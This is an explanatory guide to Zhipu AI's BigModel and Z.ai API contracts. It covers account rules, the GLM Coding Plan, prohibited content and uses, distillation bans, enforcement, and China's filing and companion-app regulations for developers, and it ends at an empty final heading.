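# Zhipu AI's Developer Terms for the BigModel and Z.ai API Platforms

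## Which agreement applies to a developer

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops GLM, a family of large language models. Developers can buy access through BigModel, which serves mainland China, or Z.ai, which serves the rest of the world. Each platform has its own contract, with a different contracting company, different account rules and a different list of prohibited uses.

A developer can learn little about who the contracting party is from the name Z.ai alone, because the Beijing Municipal Government's English pages use it for the company and it is also the name of the international platform. The company's full name is now 北京智谱华章科技股份有限公司, which it uses in its first environmental, social and governance report (Zhipu AI, 2026). It grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's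 GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). It listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the code 02513, according to *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026), a press release issued that day by Cyberport, a Hong Kong technology park.

An API platform sells access to a model, which the buyer builds into a product. A developer opens an account, gets a key (a string that works like a password) and writes software that sends requests to the platform's servers and receives the model's output. The person who types a question into the finished app has no contract with the platform and may not know which model answers. The platform can reach that person only through the developer, and both contracts make the developer responsible. Under clause 3.5 of the BigModel agreement, a developer who serves third parties with the platform's models carries all the resulting duties and liabilities.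 Clause 1(b) of Z.ai's Additional Terms, the part written for API customers, also requires the developer to make its own agreement with end users and manage their behavior, so an app without user terms does not meet the Z.ai contract's requirements.

### Telling the two contracts apart

Which agreement applies depends on the platform where the developer has an account, not on the developer's nationality or location. Zhipu AI's *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024), the BigModel user agreement, is a contract with Zhipu's Beijing company. Clause 3.6 expressly covers use from overseas, so a developer in Berlin with a BigModel account is still under the Beijing contract and must also comply with foreign law. Z.ai's *Terms of Use* (2026) are a contract with JINGSHENG HENGXING TECHNOLOGY PTE.LTD, a Singapore company.

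A reviewer who has only the source code can look at the address the software sends requests to. Zhipu AI gives open.bigmodel.cn as the host for BigModel's general API, and calls to the international platform go to api.z.ai. The address is good but not conclusive evidence of which agreement applies, because a reseller may hold the account. The registration record and invoices should confirm it.

Links in the technical documentation are a less reliable guide. Zhipu AI's *内容安全*, the reference page for BigModel's content-checking service, lists a BigModel server address, but its "licence" field links to the terms of chat.z.ai and its contact address is at Z.ai. The link and contact address look like boilerplate that Zhipu reuses across its technical files. A developer with a BigModel account who followed the link would be reading terms on a different site.

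The Singapore and Beijing companies appear to be under common control, but the ownership link between them has not been established. They share branding, and both platforms sell GLM models. The Singapore company's *Privacy Policy* (2025) refers to affiliates in a "Z.ai Group" and gives an office address on Anson Road. Each company also claims the intellectual property as its own. The Beijing company does so in clause 7.2 of its agreement, together with unnamed "relevant rights holders", and the Singapore company does so in clause V.1 of its terms. This evidence does not include a company filing that names JINGSHENG HENGXING as a Zhipu subsidiary. The list of subsidiaries in the accounts that Zhipu publishes as a listed company could settle the question.

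In the *Terms of Use*, "we" means only the Singapore company, although the *Privacy Policy* uses the word to include its affiliates. The difference matters mostly in a dispute, because a Z.ai customer's claim under the *Terms of Use* would be against the Singapore company, and the listed company in Beijing may not be liable.

### The documents and their versions

Neither contract is a single page. The index in Zhipu AI's *智谱AI开放文档*, BigModel's documentation site, has separate entries for the user agreement and for a string of other rules. The main documents on both sides are these:

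| Platform | Document | Function |
|---|---|---|
| BigModel | 用户协议 (user agreement) | Main contract with the account holder |
| BigModel | 服务协议 (service agreement) | Terms of service and use |
| BigModel | 安全与风险提示 (safety and risk notice) | Advice on building the API into a product safely, including robustness and fairness |
| BigModel | 自律性原则声明 (statement of self-discipline) | Zhipu's declared principles for the use of AI |
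| BigModel | 内容安全 (content safety) | Explanation of how Zhipu screens content |
| BigModel | 模型备案 (model filing) | List of Zhipu's own services on file with the regulator |
| BigModel | 订阅服务协议 (subscription agreement) | Terms for subscriptions |
| BigModel | 隐私政策 (privacy policy) | Handling of personal information |
| Z.ai | Terms of Use | Main contract for all users |
| Z.ai | Additional Terms for API Services | Extra terms for businesses and developers; they prevail in a conflict |
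| Z.ai | Privacy Policy | Personal data of individual users |
| Z.ai | Data Processing Addendum | Personal data that API customers send; part of the Additional Terms |
| Z.ai | Subscription terms | Fees, renewal and the GLM Coding Plan |

Zhipu's one-line descriptions barely distinguish the service agreement from the user agreement, so a careful developer will read both. The index also lists a commercial licence for models (模型商用许可协议), a top-up agreement that takes effect when the buyer clicks the purchase button, and an agreement for moving an account to a different legal entity. The last matters to anyone who starts a project on a personal account and later founds a company.

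Both companies also bind users to material outside the main text, so a rule in a help page can have contractual force. The opening of the BigModel agreement requires users to follow the platform's usage rules, content-review notes, interface documentation and notices. Z.ai's "Platform Rules" cover both existing and future guidelines and announcements.

BigModel and Z.ai treat separately negotiated contracts differently. On BigModel, a separately signed document overrides any conflicting part of the standard agreement. Under clause XII.1 of the Z.ai *Terms of Use*, the online terms replace earlier written or verbal agreements on the same subject. A company that signs a negotiated contract and later clicks through the standard Z.ai terms should get written confirmation that the negotiated contract still applies.

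BigModel clause numbers here follow the copy of the terms on AWS's China marketplace, which took effect on 3 June 2024. Z.ai clause numbers follow the terms of 14 April 2026. No later version of the BigModel terms was available for comparison, so any clause may have changed since. Zhipu's legal name has changed from the one in the 2024 text, 北京智谱华章科技有限公司, which has the suffix of a limited company, to one with the suffix of a joint-stock company. The version on BigModel's own site governs a new account, so a reviewer should check each BigModel clause cited here against that version before finding a breach.

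### Accounts, identity and age

BigModel users register with a mobile number they have the rights to. Accounts are either individual or enterprise, and under clause 2.2 users should choose according to the capacity in which they act and their actual use. A founder who runs the company's product on an individual account has chosen the wrong type. Under clause 2.3, an account holder cannot validly let anyone else use the account unless the platform agrees. Zhipu may freeze or close accounts if it finds that one person has improperly registered several.

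Users must register or pass a real-name check before they can use the service. Where the law requires Zhipu to verify identities, Zhipu may repeat the check from time to time, and users must supply current and truthful details. If the details are false or out of date, Zhipu can require a new check and suspend or end the service. It can also close an account if the contact details stop working and the user does not replace them within three working days of a request.

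Z.ai's terms have no matching real-name clause. Visitors can open parts of the platform without an account, though the core features may require one. The Singapore company may review registration details, and may delete an account if key details are false or if it can no longer reach the holder. It places more emphasis on protecting the API key. Users must not share the key or put it in code that runs in a browser, where any visitor could copy it, and they must pay any charges from a leaked key.

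BigModel has stricter rules on minors than Z.ai. Under clauses 3.8 and 11, nobody under 18 may use paid services, and minors may use the free features only for study and with a guardian's consent. If someone without the necessary legal capacity registers improperly, the agreement is void from the start under clause 2.1. Z.ai asks minors to read the terms with a guardian. The *Privacy Policy* describes the services as not intended for people under 18, but also allows them to use the services with a parent's permission. These rules apply to the account holder and don't determine whether a developer may build a product for children.

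On BigModel, a developer's rights also depend on whether they pay. Clause 7.2 limits the unpaid features to non-commercial, personal research and study, while paying users get a non-exclusive, non-transferable licence for commercial use. Zhipu's documentation lists seven models as "free", including GLM-4.7-Flash. Under the clause's 2024 wording, a start-up that runs a commercial app on one of them is in breach, even though the API accepts its calls. Most of those models are probably newer than the clause, and Zhipu may have relaxed it, so a developer who plans to rely on a free model should ask Zhipu to confirm the current terms in writing.

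### Acceptance and changes

A BigModel user accepts the agreement by agreeing to the text and completing registration. A Z.ai user accepts by clicking to confirm or by using the service, whichever happens first, so a single test call is enough.

Clause XII.2 of the *Terms of Use* contains two rules on amendment that are hard to reconcile. The Singapore company undertakes to notify users of changes "with at least 30 days advance notice", but under the next sentence changes take effect "as soon as they are posted on our website". The two rules are compatible if the company announces a change, waits 30 days and only then posts the new text. Clause XI.1 supports this reading because it lets a user leave by rejecting proposed changes "before they take effect", which would be impossible if changes always took effect immediately. But the opening paragraph treats posting updated terms as one way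 of giving notice, and continued use after notice as consent. On that reading, users get no 30-day period before changes take effect.

A developer could make a decent argument for the 30 days in a dispute, but it would be unwise to plan a product around them. It is safer to treat the posting date as the effective date, save a dated copy of every document at launch, and check the pages on a schedule. A user who objects must stop using the service and ask in writing for the account to be closed, so a developer with a live product needs another model supplier ready.

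The 2024 BigModel agreement has no fixed notice period. Zhipu can give notice by platform announcement, internal message, text message or email, and under clause 6.2 the notice counts as delivered once it has been sent successfully. A user may leave before a change takes effect, and Zhipu may close the account of anyone who expressly refuses the new version.

### The GLM Coding Plan

Z.ai also sells a subscription called the GLM Coding Plan, starting at $18 a month. Subscribers get an API key, but their licence is much narrower than the one for ordinary API access. They may use the plan's quota only inside tools that Z.ai has approved, and may not call the models from their own applications, bots, websites or online services without a separate written agreement. They may not resell the plan's capacity or give it away. The individual plan is for one natural person, who may not share it with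 colleagues, customers or friends.

The approved list began with programming tools such as Claude Code, Cursor and Cline. It now also includes general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and a role-play chat program, SillyTavern, which Z.ai serves with lower priority when demand is high. A tool is allowed only if it is on the current list, which Z.ai can change.

Organisations can buy a team version with a minimum of two seats. Each seat serves one member, and an administrator can reassign it. Members may still use the subscription only with approved tools. A team plan lets colleagues share a subscription, but it does not permit the organisation to run a product on it.

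Z.ai can slow down, freeze or restrict an account that breaks these rules, and may ban one after more than three violations. A flagged user can appeal through the console. Subscriptions renew automatically, and Z.ai gives no refunds except where the law requires them. Z.ai gives the cancellation deadline as 24 hours before the next billing date on one page and three days before on another, so it is safer to cancel at least three days ahead.

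The plan is also sold in China. On 30 July 2026, Zhipu AI released a new version on BigModel that meters use in credits based on tokens, and announced it the same day in *老用户权益说明* (2026). Existing subscribers kept their prices and quotas for the rest of their term. BigModel has its own subscription agreement, so a Chinese subscriber should read that rather than assume the Z.ai wording applies.

Suppose two founders in Lisbon are building a customer-service chatbot for online shops. One of them buys an individual Coding Plan on Z.ai and puts the key on the chatbot's server. When the chatbot calls the general API, the platform returns error 1113, "Insufficient Balance", because the plan's quota does not cover such calls. If the account has a prepaid balance, the calls succeed, but the platform charges them to that balance and the subscription goes unused.

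The founder then finds the plan's own address, which differs from the general one by the word "coding", and sets the chatbot to use it. Even if the calls now succeed, the company is in breach, because the chatbot is not an approved tool and because the shops and their customers are using a quota that Z.ai licensed to one person. Z.ai may suspend the service and take back the remaining quota, and the chatbot would then stop working.

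The founders needed an ordinary API account with a prepaid balance. Clause 1(a) of the Additional Terms lets the account holder build the API into applications for end users, subject to the rules on permitted uses. The founder who has the Coding Plan can keep it for writing the chatbot's code in Claude Code. The other founder needs a separate subscription, or the two can buy two team seats.

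## Checking whether a planned use is allowed

An ordinary API account lets a developer build a commercial product, but both contracts prohibit certain content, whole lines of business and some ways of using the models. A developer can check a plan against four things: the content the product will handle, the field it works in, how it interacts technically with the platform, and whether it competes with Zhipu. The check also has to cover customers' behavior, because the developer is responsible for it and clause 1(f) of Z.ai's Additional Terms explicitly applies to end users.

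### Content

Clause 3.3 of the BigModel agreement forbids 20 categories of content, both in text that users send to the platform and in text that they induce the model to produce. A forum that uses GLM to detect hate speech therefore sends forbidden text whenever it checks a hateful post, and the clause has no exception for this. Zhipu AI seems unlikely to enforce the clause against such a filter, since it offers a service on the same platform that checks for pornography, violence and illegal content.

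Several categories are political. Users may not oppose the basic principles of the constitution, subvert state power, harm the nation's honor and interests, incite unlawful assemblies or demonstrations, or act in the name of an unlawful civil organization. The ban on "feudal superstition" could apply to a horoscope app. The nineteenth category is the "seven bottom lines": law, the socialist system, the national interest, citizens' lawful rights, public order, morality and the truthfulness of information.

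The list appears to come from Chinese internet regulation. Clause 3.13 names eleven laws and regulations that users must obey, including the Cybersecurity Law, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI and the provisions on governing online content. The same 20 categories appear in the same order, almost word for word, in SiliconFlow's *SiliconCloud 平台产品用户协议* (2025), the user agreement of another Beijing API platform. The match is only limited evidence of that origin, because the two agreements also share a passage on leaked passwords, so one company may have copied the other, or both may have used a template. A use that fails BigModel's content test would also fail SiliconFlow's.

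Z.ai's list, in clause III.3, has 13 items and drops most of the references to the Chinese state.

| Subject | BigModel, clause 3.3 | Z.ai, clause III.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Opposing the constitution's basic principles, subverting state power, harming national honor or interests | Threatening national security or critical infrastructure; harming any country's national interests |
| Hatred and violence | Inciting regional or ethnic hatred; spreading violence or terror; inciting crime | Inciting racial discrimination or hate crimes; promoting extremism or terrorism |
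| Religion | Undermining state religious policy; promoting cults | Undermining freedom of religion; inciting religious discrimination |
| Sexual content | Obscene or pornographic content | The same, plus sexually explicit or "suggestive" content |
| False information | Rumors that disturb public order | False information that may mislead or harm people |
| Personal information | Content involving other people's privacy or personal information | Collecting, inferring or generating it without authorization |
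| Children | Harming minors' rights or health | Endangering or exploiting children; building products "inappropriate for minors" |
| Self-harm | No separate item | Promoting it or giving instructions |
| Copyright | Other people's works that may lead to a dispute | Violating the rights of any third party |

Z.ai's wording is more familiar to a Western developer, but it isn't always narrower. Read literally, the ban on products "inappropriate for minors" would stop a wine merchant from running a chatbot. The terms also ban harming the "national interests of any country or jurisdiction" but don't define those interests, which conflict between countries. A tool that helps one country's exporters argue against another's tariffs arguably harms the second country's interests. This item gives the Singapore company a ground for objecting to political products, and a developer can do little beyond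 recognizing that.

BigModel's item on personal information is equally hard to apply literally, because it would cover any email with a name in it. Clause 3.11 points to a milder rule, under which developers and end users should avoid entering personal information unless the service needs it and they understand the risks. The item is probably meant to prevent the exposure of private details, but a developer whose product depends on such details should record why it needs them.

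### Field of use

Both contracts ban "any" decision-making and any service whose provider must hold a qualification, which rules out many products with harmless content. Z.ai's terms name far more fields than BigModel's, some in clause III.6 and others in clause 1(f) of the Additional Terms.

| Field | BigModel, clause 3.4 | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and legal services | Named | Named |
| Finance, investment, insurance, credit | Not named | Named |
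| Education | Not named | Named |
| Employment and housing | Not named | Named |
| News reporting | Not named | Named |
| Political campaigns | Not named | Bans content "intended for or related to" them |
| Decision-making | All | All |

BigModel's list is open-ended ("including but not limited to"), so the ban may also cover a field it doesn't name if the law requires a qualification for it. Holding the relevant license doesn't clearly help a developer, because the BigModel ban applies to the type of service and has no exception for qualified providers. Z.ai's Additional Terms also ban those services outright for API customers. Clause III.3 suggests that qualified services are sometimes allowed, since it requires users to have the qualifications that local law demands, but the Additional Terms prevail.

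The ban on decision-making is best read as a ban on leaving decisions with real consequences to the model. A literal reading would also forbid spam filters, which decide which messages to hide, and software agents, which decide which tool to use next. That would conflict with Zhipu's own platform, since Zhipu documents tool use and sells agents on BigModel. The narrower reading also fits clause 8.3, under which the model's output is neither advice nor a decision and users are to form their own judgment.

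The narrow reading is harder to defend under Z.ai's terms, because clause III.6(a) gives "high-risk automated decision-making" only as an example of what it bans. The ban therefore also covers low-risk decisions and decisions with human review. Having a person make the final decision is still worth doing, but it doesn't guarantee compliance with either contract.

Zhipu's marketing conflicts with these rules. In its BigModel documentation, Zhipu AI promotes tools for matching people to jobs, comparing CVs with vacancies, and marking homework and essays, as well as applications for the financial industry. It also publishes "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an AI agent can load. One skill, listed on AI SkillHub as *glmv-resume-screen*, screens CVs. Another analyzes stock charts, financial documents and market data, according to *zai-org/glm-skills*, Vibe Index's entry for Zhipu's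 official collection.

Some of these uses conflict with the BigModel agreement more than others. A bank can summarize financial reports without giving anyone regulated advice, and a teacher can check the marks that a tool suggests. Job matching is harder to reconcile with a ban on any decision-making, because its purpose is to sort people. A developer could argue that Zhipu has authorized what it teaches customers to build, and the agreement supports this argument by binding users to the platform's usage guides. But a guide doesn't waive the agreement's restrictions, and Zhipu can take it down at any time. A developer whose product depends on such a use being allowed should get a separately signed agreement.

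The argument is weaker for a Z.ai customer because the guides come from the other company's platform and the Additional Terms name employment, education and finance.

### Technical conduct

The technical rules are nearly the same on both platforms, and an ordinary product rarely breaks them. Under clause 3.4 of the BigModel agreement and clause 1(f) of the Additional Terms, developers may not:

- try to extract data, parameters or code from the platform
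- reverse-engineer it
- remove copyright information
- tamper with the software or interfere with the platform's operation
- connect through third-party tools that the platform has not authorized
- use the models to generate malicious code

The rule on third-party tools is less strict than it sounds. Zhipu's documentation has guides to connecting through LangChain, a popular open-source library, and through software written for OpenAI's API, so a developer who follows them has good evidence of authorization. If the documentation doesn't cover a tool, it is safer to ask Zhipu.

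Neither contract exempts defensive security work from the ban on malicious code, so a penetration tester who asks GLM for a working exploit is in breach even with the target's consent. Z.ai users also may not bypass the platform's security measures or spread methods for doing so. Under clause III.7, they may report "vulnerabilities or defects" privately but may not publish them. A paper describing a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety rules) would probably breach both provisions. The BigModel agreement has no matching ban on publication, but Zhipu could still object under its general clause against uses that may harm its interests.

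### Competing models and products

Clause 3.4 of the BigModel agreement restricts distillation, which means training a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one. Developers may not use the platform's models, prompts or generated content to develop, train, label, fine-tune or improve any model outside the platform. They also may not use the platform's models to develop or improve algorithms or models that compete with Zhipu.

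The first restriction is much broader because it applies even when the new model is no threat to Zhipu. "Labeling" covers the common practice of asking GLM to sort thousands of examples into categories and then training a classifier on the result. Storing GLM's answers in a database doesn't violate this clause because it doesn't train a model.

An exception allows developers to use the models in combination with their own specific business scenarios. It is unclear whether this lets a company train a private model for its own business or only confirms that it may build the API into its products. The corresponding clause in Z.ai's Additional Terms supports the second reading, because it makes an exception for "authorized integration with your specific business scenarios", and integrating a model into a product is different from training a new one. Under Z.ai's terms, customers own their outputs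 as far as the law allows, but they still agree not to train other models on them.

BigModel customers can fine-tune models on the platform, and the ban on training outside models doesn't stop them from using GLM's output to do so. Clause 3.10 makes them responsible for the result.

Similar bans exist elsewhere. SiliconFlow forbids customers to use any content from its service for machine learning, without even an exception for business scenarios.

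Clause 7.3 of the BigModel agreement extends the competition rule from models to products. Without written consent, a developer may not use the platform to build products or services that compete with it, or offer third parties software with essentially the same functions. Zhipu sells its own agents for translation, contract analysis, invoice recognition and quality checks on sales calls, so a start-up that builds a translation app on GLM could be competing with Zhipu. The clause can't sensibly forbid every such app, because it also confirms that paying customers may use the models commercially. The risk is greater for a company that resells general access to the models or copies one of Zhipu's agents. Z.ai's clause III.4(f) covers "algorithms, models, or technologies" that compete directly or indirectly, but has no separate ban on competing products.

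Models with open licenses offer a way around the training ban. Zhipu has released the weights (the numerical values a model learns in training) of GLM-4.5 and several later models under the MIT license. Anyone may use, modify and sell copies of them as long as they keep the copyright notice, and the license doesn't restrict training on their output. A company that downloads such a model and runs it on its own servers has not used the API to produce that output. The BigModel agreement refers to "models within the platform", which could include a downloaded copy of the same model, but because the agreement is about using the platform, it is better read as not covering downloaded copies.

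A developer who relies on this route should be able to prove where the training data came from, because text from the API and text from a downloaded copy look alike. Generation logs and a record of the exact model version help to show this. The developer must also check that version's license, since Zhipu uses a separate commercial license for some models.

### Dangers that neither contract names

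Neither contract mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. BigModel's general bans on endangering national security, on spreading terror or inciting crime, and on anything the law prohibits would cover a request for help making one. Clause 3.13 also requires users to obey China's Criminal Law. Z.ai has comparable bans on terrorism, threats to national security and illegal activity. It also forbids instructions for "dangerous activities that could lead to serious harm or death", which is the closest either list comes to describing help with making these weapons. Its separate clause on military use may also apply.

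These clauses justify closing the account of someone who is trying to make a nerve agent. They give much less guidance to a laboratory that studies pathogens to develop vaccines, because neither contract distinguishes legitimate research from dangerous assistance. The laboratory should describe its work to the platform before it starts. It should also read BigModel's safety notice and statement of principles, since either could contain a more specific rule.

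### Enforcement

Under clause 3.3 of the BigModel terms, Zhipu can delete or block forbidden content and report the user to the authorities. The sentence granting the reporting power is garbled in the 2024 text, apparently because a word is missing. Clause 4.3 repeats the power more clearly and applies it to improper conduct and any other situation in which Zhipu thinks it should end the service.

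Under clause 4.3, the platform may block information or end the service and notify both the user and the authorities. The user may then object and supply evidence, but the clause does not require Zhipu to hear the developer before it makes a report. Because the account belongs to the developer, Zhipu may name the developer first in a report about an end user's message. A developer who can match each request to an end user can better explain what happened.

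Clause 12.1 also lets Zhipu examine registration data and how a customer uses the service. If it suspects a problem, it can ask the customer to explain or correct it, and can block or delete data if it doesn't get a reasonable answer in a reasonable time. It can suspend or end the service if it has enough evidence of a breach, without waiting for a court or regulator. It can delete some material without notice, including content it has reason to believe is fraudulent or against the public interest. Clause 5.2 allows it to close accounts for serious or repeated violations, and to cut off a user who returns under another person's name.

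The Singapore company has similar powers to investigate, delete content and close accounts. Clause II allows it to restrict access when a user is in breach "in our sole and absolute opinion", which leaves the user little room to dispute the facts. Clause XII.8 entitles it to compensation for losses including reputational damage, legal costs and fines. Unlike BigModel's terms, the Z.ai terms give the company no general power to report users to the authorities, though the law may still require it to disclose information.

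Neither contract gives figures or examples to show how strictly either company applies its rules. Automatic filtering is a more routine control. According to the CV-screening skill's instructions, as reproduced by AI SkillHub, a "warning" field in the response means a safety review has blocked content. Such a filter can catch a forbidden sentence, but it is poorly suited to detecting whether a permitted sentence is part of an unlicensed medical service. A product that has run for months without an error message may therefore still be in breach.

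### Three products under both contracts

A symptom checker asks about a fever or a rash and suggests what may be wrong. Its content is unlikely to cause trouble on either platform, but it fails the second step on both. BigModel's terms list medical services, and Z.ai's list healthcare and medical decisions and also forbid using the models as a substitute for professional care. A notice that the app "does not give medical advice" doesn't change what it does, and a hospital's license doesn't create an exception. An app that books appointments and reminds patients about them is a safer use of GLM, because neither task normally requires a medical qualification. It should leave a nurse to decide how urgently a patient needs care.

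The CV screener is a closer case on BigModel. Zhipu's own skill takes up to 50 CVs and a list of criteria, and returns a table that marks each candidate as suitable, partly suitable or unsuitable, with reasons. In the sample output, the model rejects a candidate who has one year of experience and no Python. The *GLM-V-Resume-Screen* listing on ClawHub, a registry of agent skills, describes its intended uses as filtering CVs and evaluating applications in batches. The skill needs a key from Zhipu's platform, so Zhipu is offering BigModel customers a tool for a use that clause 3.4 appears to forbid.

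The skill's instructions require the agent to show the complete table because users need the analysis "to decide", which suggests that Zhipu regards the recruiter as the decision-maker. A BigModel developer who copies that design has a reasonable argument that the use is allowed, but should still get written permission before selling the product. On Z.ai, the same screener conflicts with both the ban on decision-making and the express mention of employment, and it needs proper authorization to process candidates' personal information. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format, without scoring or rejecting anyone, would be easier to defend on either platform.

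The third product is a small model that sorts an online shop's customer emails. The shop plans to label 50,000 old messages with GLM, train the model on those labels, and run it on its own server. The model doesn't compete with Zhipu, but the training ban in both contracts covers labeling data for an outside model. The shop could rely on the exception for its own business scenario, but that argument is weak on BigModel and weaker on Z.ai. Its better options are to sort each new email directly through the API, fine-tune a model on BigModel, or produce the labels with a GLM model downloaded under the MIT license.

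## Launching a public product in China

A developer whose planned use passes the contract checks still has to meet regulatory requirements before offering the product to the public in mainland China. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法, 2023), issued by seven government departments and in effect since 15 August 2023. The BigModel agreement leaves compliance to the developer.

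### Who counts as a provider

The Measures apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or similar content for the public in mainland China. Article 22 defines a provider as an organization or individual that supplies such a service, including through an API. Zhipu is a provider because it sells an API. A developer who puts GLM into a public app is also a provider, because the app generates content for its users.

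Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or apply generative AI without offering it to the public in China. For example, a manufacturer whose engineers use GLM to search repair manuals is exempt. The Measures do apply to a free trial that anyone can join, because the exemption doesn't depend on price. It is less clear whether software sold only to other companies is exempt, because the Measures don't define "the public". The seller has a fair argument for exemption if only its clients' staff use the product, and a much weaker one if the clients offer it to their own customers.

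A developer who moves abroad but still serves Chinese users remains subject to the rules. Under article 20, the national regulator can have other bodies take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks them, which in practice could mean blocking the service.

Article 9 holds a provider responsible as a producer of online content, so a developer is responsible for GLM's answers. The provider must also sign a service agreement with users who register. If it finds illegal content, article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, fix the cause through measures such as retraining the model, and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law through the service, the provider must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities.

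Article 17 also requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capability" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). The Measures don't define the phrase. The 2018 rules on security assessment, which clause 3.13 of the BigModel agreement cites, apply it to forums, chat rooms, short-video services and other channels through which people express themselves or can be mobilized. A general-purpose public chatbot probably qualifies. The developer of an app that turns invoices into spreadsheets has a good argument that the requirements don't apply, but it would be safer to check with the local regulator first.

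Penalties under the Measures range from a warning to suspension of the service, and other laws can add heavier ones. App stores may also remove an app before any penalty is imposed. In July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app-store operator announced it was removing nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps because they lacked the permits needed in China, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* by 解石坡 and 赵攀 of the law firm Han Kun (2023).

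### How the BigModel agreement passes the duties on

Clause 3.7 of the 2024 agreement makes the developer responsible for algorithm filing, security assessment, launch filing (上线备案) and any other approval the law requires. Clause 3.12 repeats this for generative products offered to the public. It also requires the developer to set up content review, user management, data security, monitoring with early warning, and emergency response. Both clauses require the developer to state truthfully which Zhipu and other models the product uses, and forbid advertising GLM in a product that doesn't contain it.

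Chinese law already requires much of this. The Provisions on Deep Synthesis (互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定, 2022), which cover AI-generated and AI-altered media, also require providers to have systems for user registration, content review, data security and emergencies. The agreement goes further mainly in its details. Article 14 of the Measures concerns illegal content, whereas clause 3.12 makes the developer deal with "illegal and undesirable" information, including anything Zhipu points out. The developer must also pass on to end users the advice in clause 3.11 about personal information, secrets and valuable intellectual property. Under clause 8.1, the developer is also liable for lawsuits and losses that its use of the platform causes Zhipu.

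Clause 3.7 requires a developer to publish the model's name, but clause 3.9 forbids displaying or mentioning Zhipu's trademarks, including "智谱" and "ChatGLM", without prior written consent. A developer who obeys clause 3.7 could therefore breach clause 3.9. The sensible reading is that the specific duty to disclose overrides the general ban, at least for a plain statement such as "This service uses" followed by the model's name and number. A Zhipu logo on the home page, or a sentence implying that Zhipu endorses the app, still needs consent.

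None of this releases Zhipu from its own duties. Clause 3.5 allocates costs between Zhipu and the developer, but a private contract can't cancel a duty that Zhipu owes the regulator. Zhipu could argue that it serves developers and not the public, though BigModel accepts individual accounts and article 22 expressly mentions programming interfaces. There are also some duties a developer can't fulfil. Article 19 lets inspectors ask about the sources, scale and type of the training data and how the algorithm works, and only Zhipu can answer those questions about GLM. Only Zhipu can retrain the hosted model after it produces illegal content, though a developer can change its prompts, add its own filter and send Zhipu the evidence.

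### Filing, registration and display

The developer should first confirm that Zhipu has filed the chosen model by looking for its exact name on Zhipu AI's model-filing page and on the official list from the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), the national internet regulator. An older filing may not cover a newly released GLM version. If the name is missing from both lists, the developer should ask Zhipu for the filing number in writing and hold the launch until it arrives.

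The next choice is between filing the product and registering it. The current practice appears in 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November 2026:

| | Filing (备案) | Registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A generative AI service in its own right | An app or function that directly calls a filed model, by API or otherwise |
| Who completes it | The national regulator | The local internet regulator |
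| New entries, September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total by 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

A typical BigModel customer needs registration. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* also says that a product built directly on a filed model will probably need only registration. The word "directly" could matter to a developer who fine-tunes GLM, since the product would then run on a model that differs from the one Zhipu filed. The local regulator should decide whether the change is large enough to require a full filing.

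Fine-tuning also makes the rules on training data apply. Article 7 of the Measures requires the data to come from lawful sources, and requires consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, gives more detailed procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the data. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts in such a competitive industry, but a developer going through an official assessment shouldn't count on leniency.

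Registration doesn't replace algorithm filing. The Guangzhou city government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, treats them as separate procedures. To file an algorithm there, a company must submit a signed commitment, an account of how it manages algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and the text that the regulator will publish. The guide cites a deadline of ten working days after the service starts. Other cities may use different forms, so the developer should ask its local office what each procedure and the security assessment require.

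Once the product is live, the notice from 国家网信办 requires it to show the name and the filing or launch number of the filed or registered model service it uses, either in a prominent place or on the product details page. A registered app can show both GLM's filing number and its own launch number, so a reviewer can check both the app and the model behind it. The requirement covers generative apps and functions already online, and the notice doesn't limit it to those that can influence public opinion.

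### Companion products

New rules took effect on 15 July 2026 for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and study tools unless these involve continuing emotional interaction, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026). The rules therefore don't apply to most business chatbots, but they may apply to BigModel customers who use CharGLM-4 or Emohaa, which Zhipu AI's documentation lists under a "humanoid" heading.

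A developer must assess the safety of a companion app and send a report to the provincial regulator when launching the app or adding companion features to an existing one. Han Kun (2026) lists further triggers, including a major change in technology and reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. An app that gains users quickly may need a second assessment soon after its first.

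The rules also require the product to tell people that they are talking to an AI, and to repeat the reminder conspicuously if they show signs of dependence. The developer may not aim to replace users' social lives or make them addicted. Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reports that the rules also ban emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions. According to Han Kun (2026), minors may not be offered virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other kinds of companion. If a user faces a clear risk to life or a major financial loss, the service must intervene and, where necessary, contact a guardian or emergency contact.

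Training on these conversations requires the user's separate consent. This requirement may conflict with clause 10.2 of the BigModel agreement, which lets Zhipu use platform data to maintain and improve its products unless the parties agree otherwise. If "improve" includes training, a companion developer should either sign an agreement with Zhipu that excludes training or get user consent that covers training by Zhipu.

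It remains unclear which duties fall on the developer of a companion app and which fall on the company supplying its model. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, 2026) criticizes the new rules for defining the regulated parties poorly and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. Until regulators clarify the division, the developer should assume that it has to meet all the duties.

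### Labels, logs and complaints

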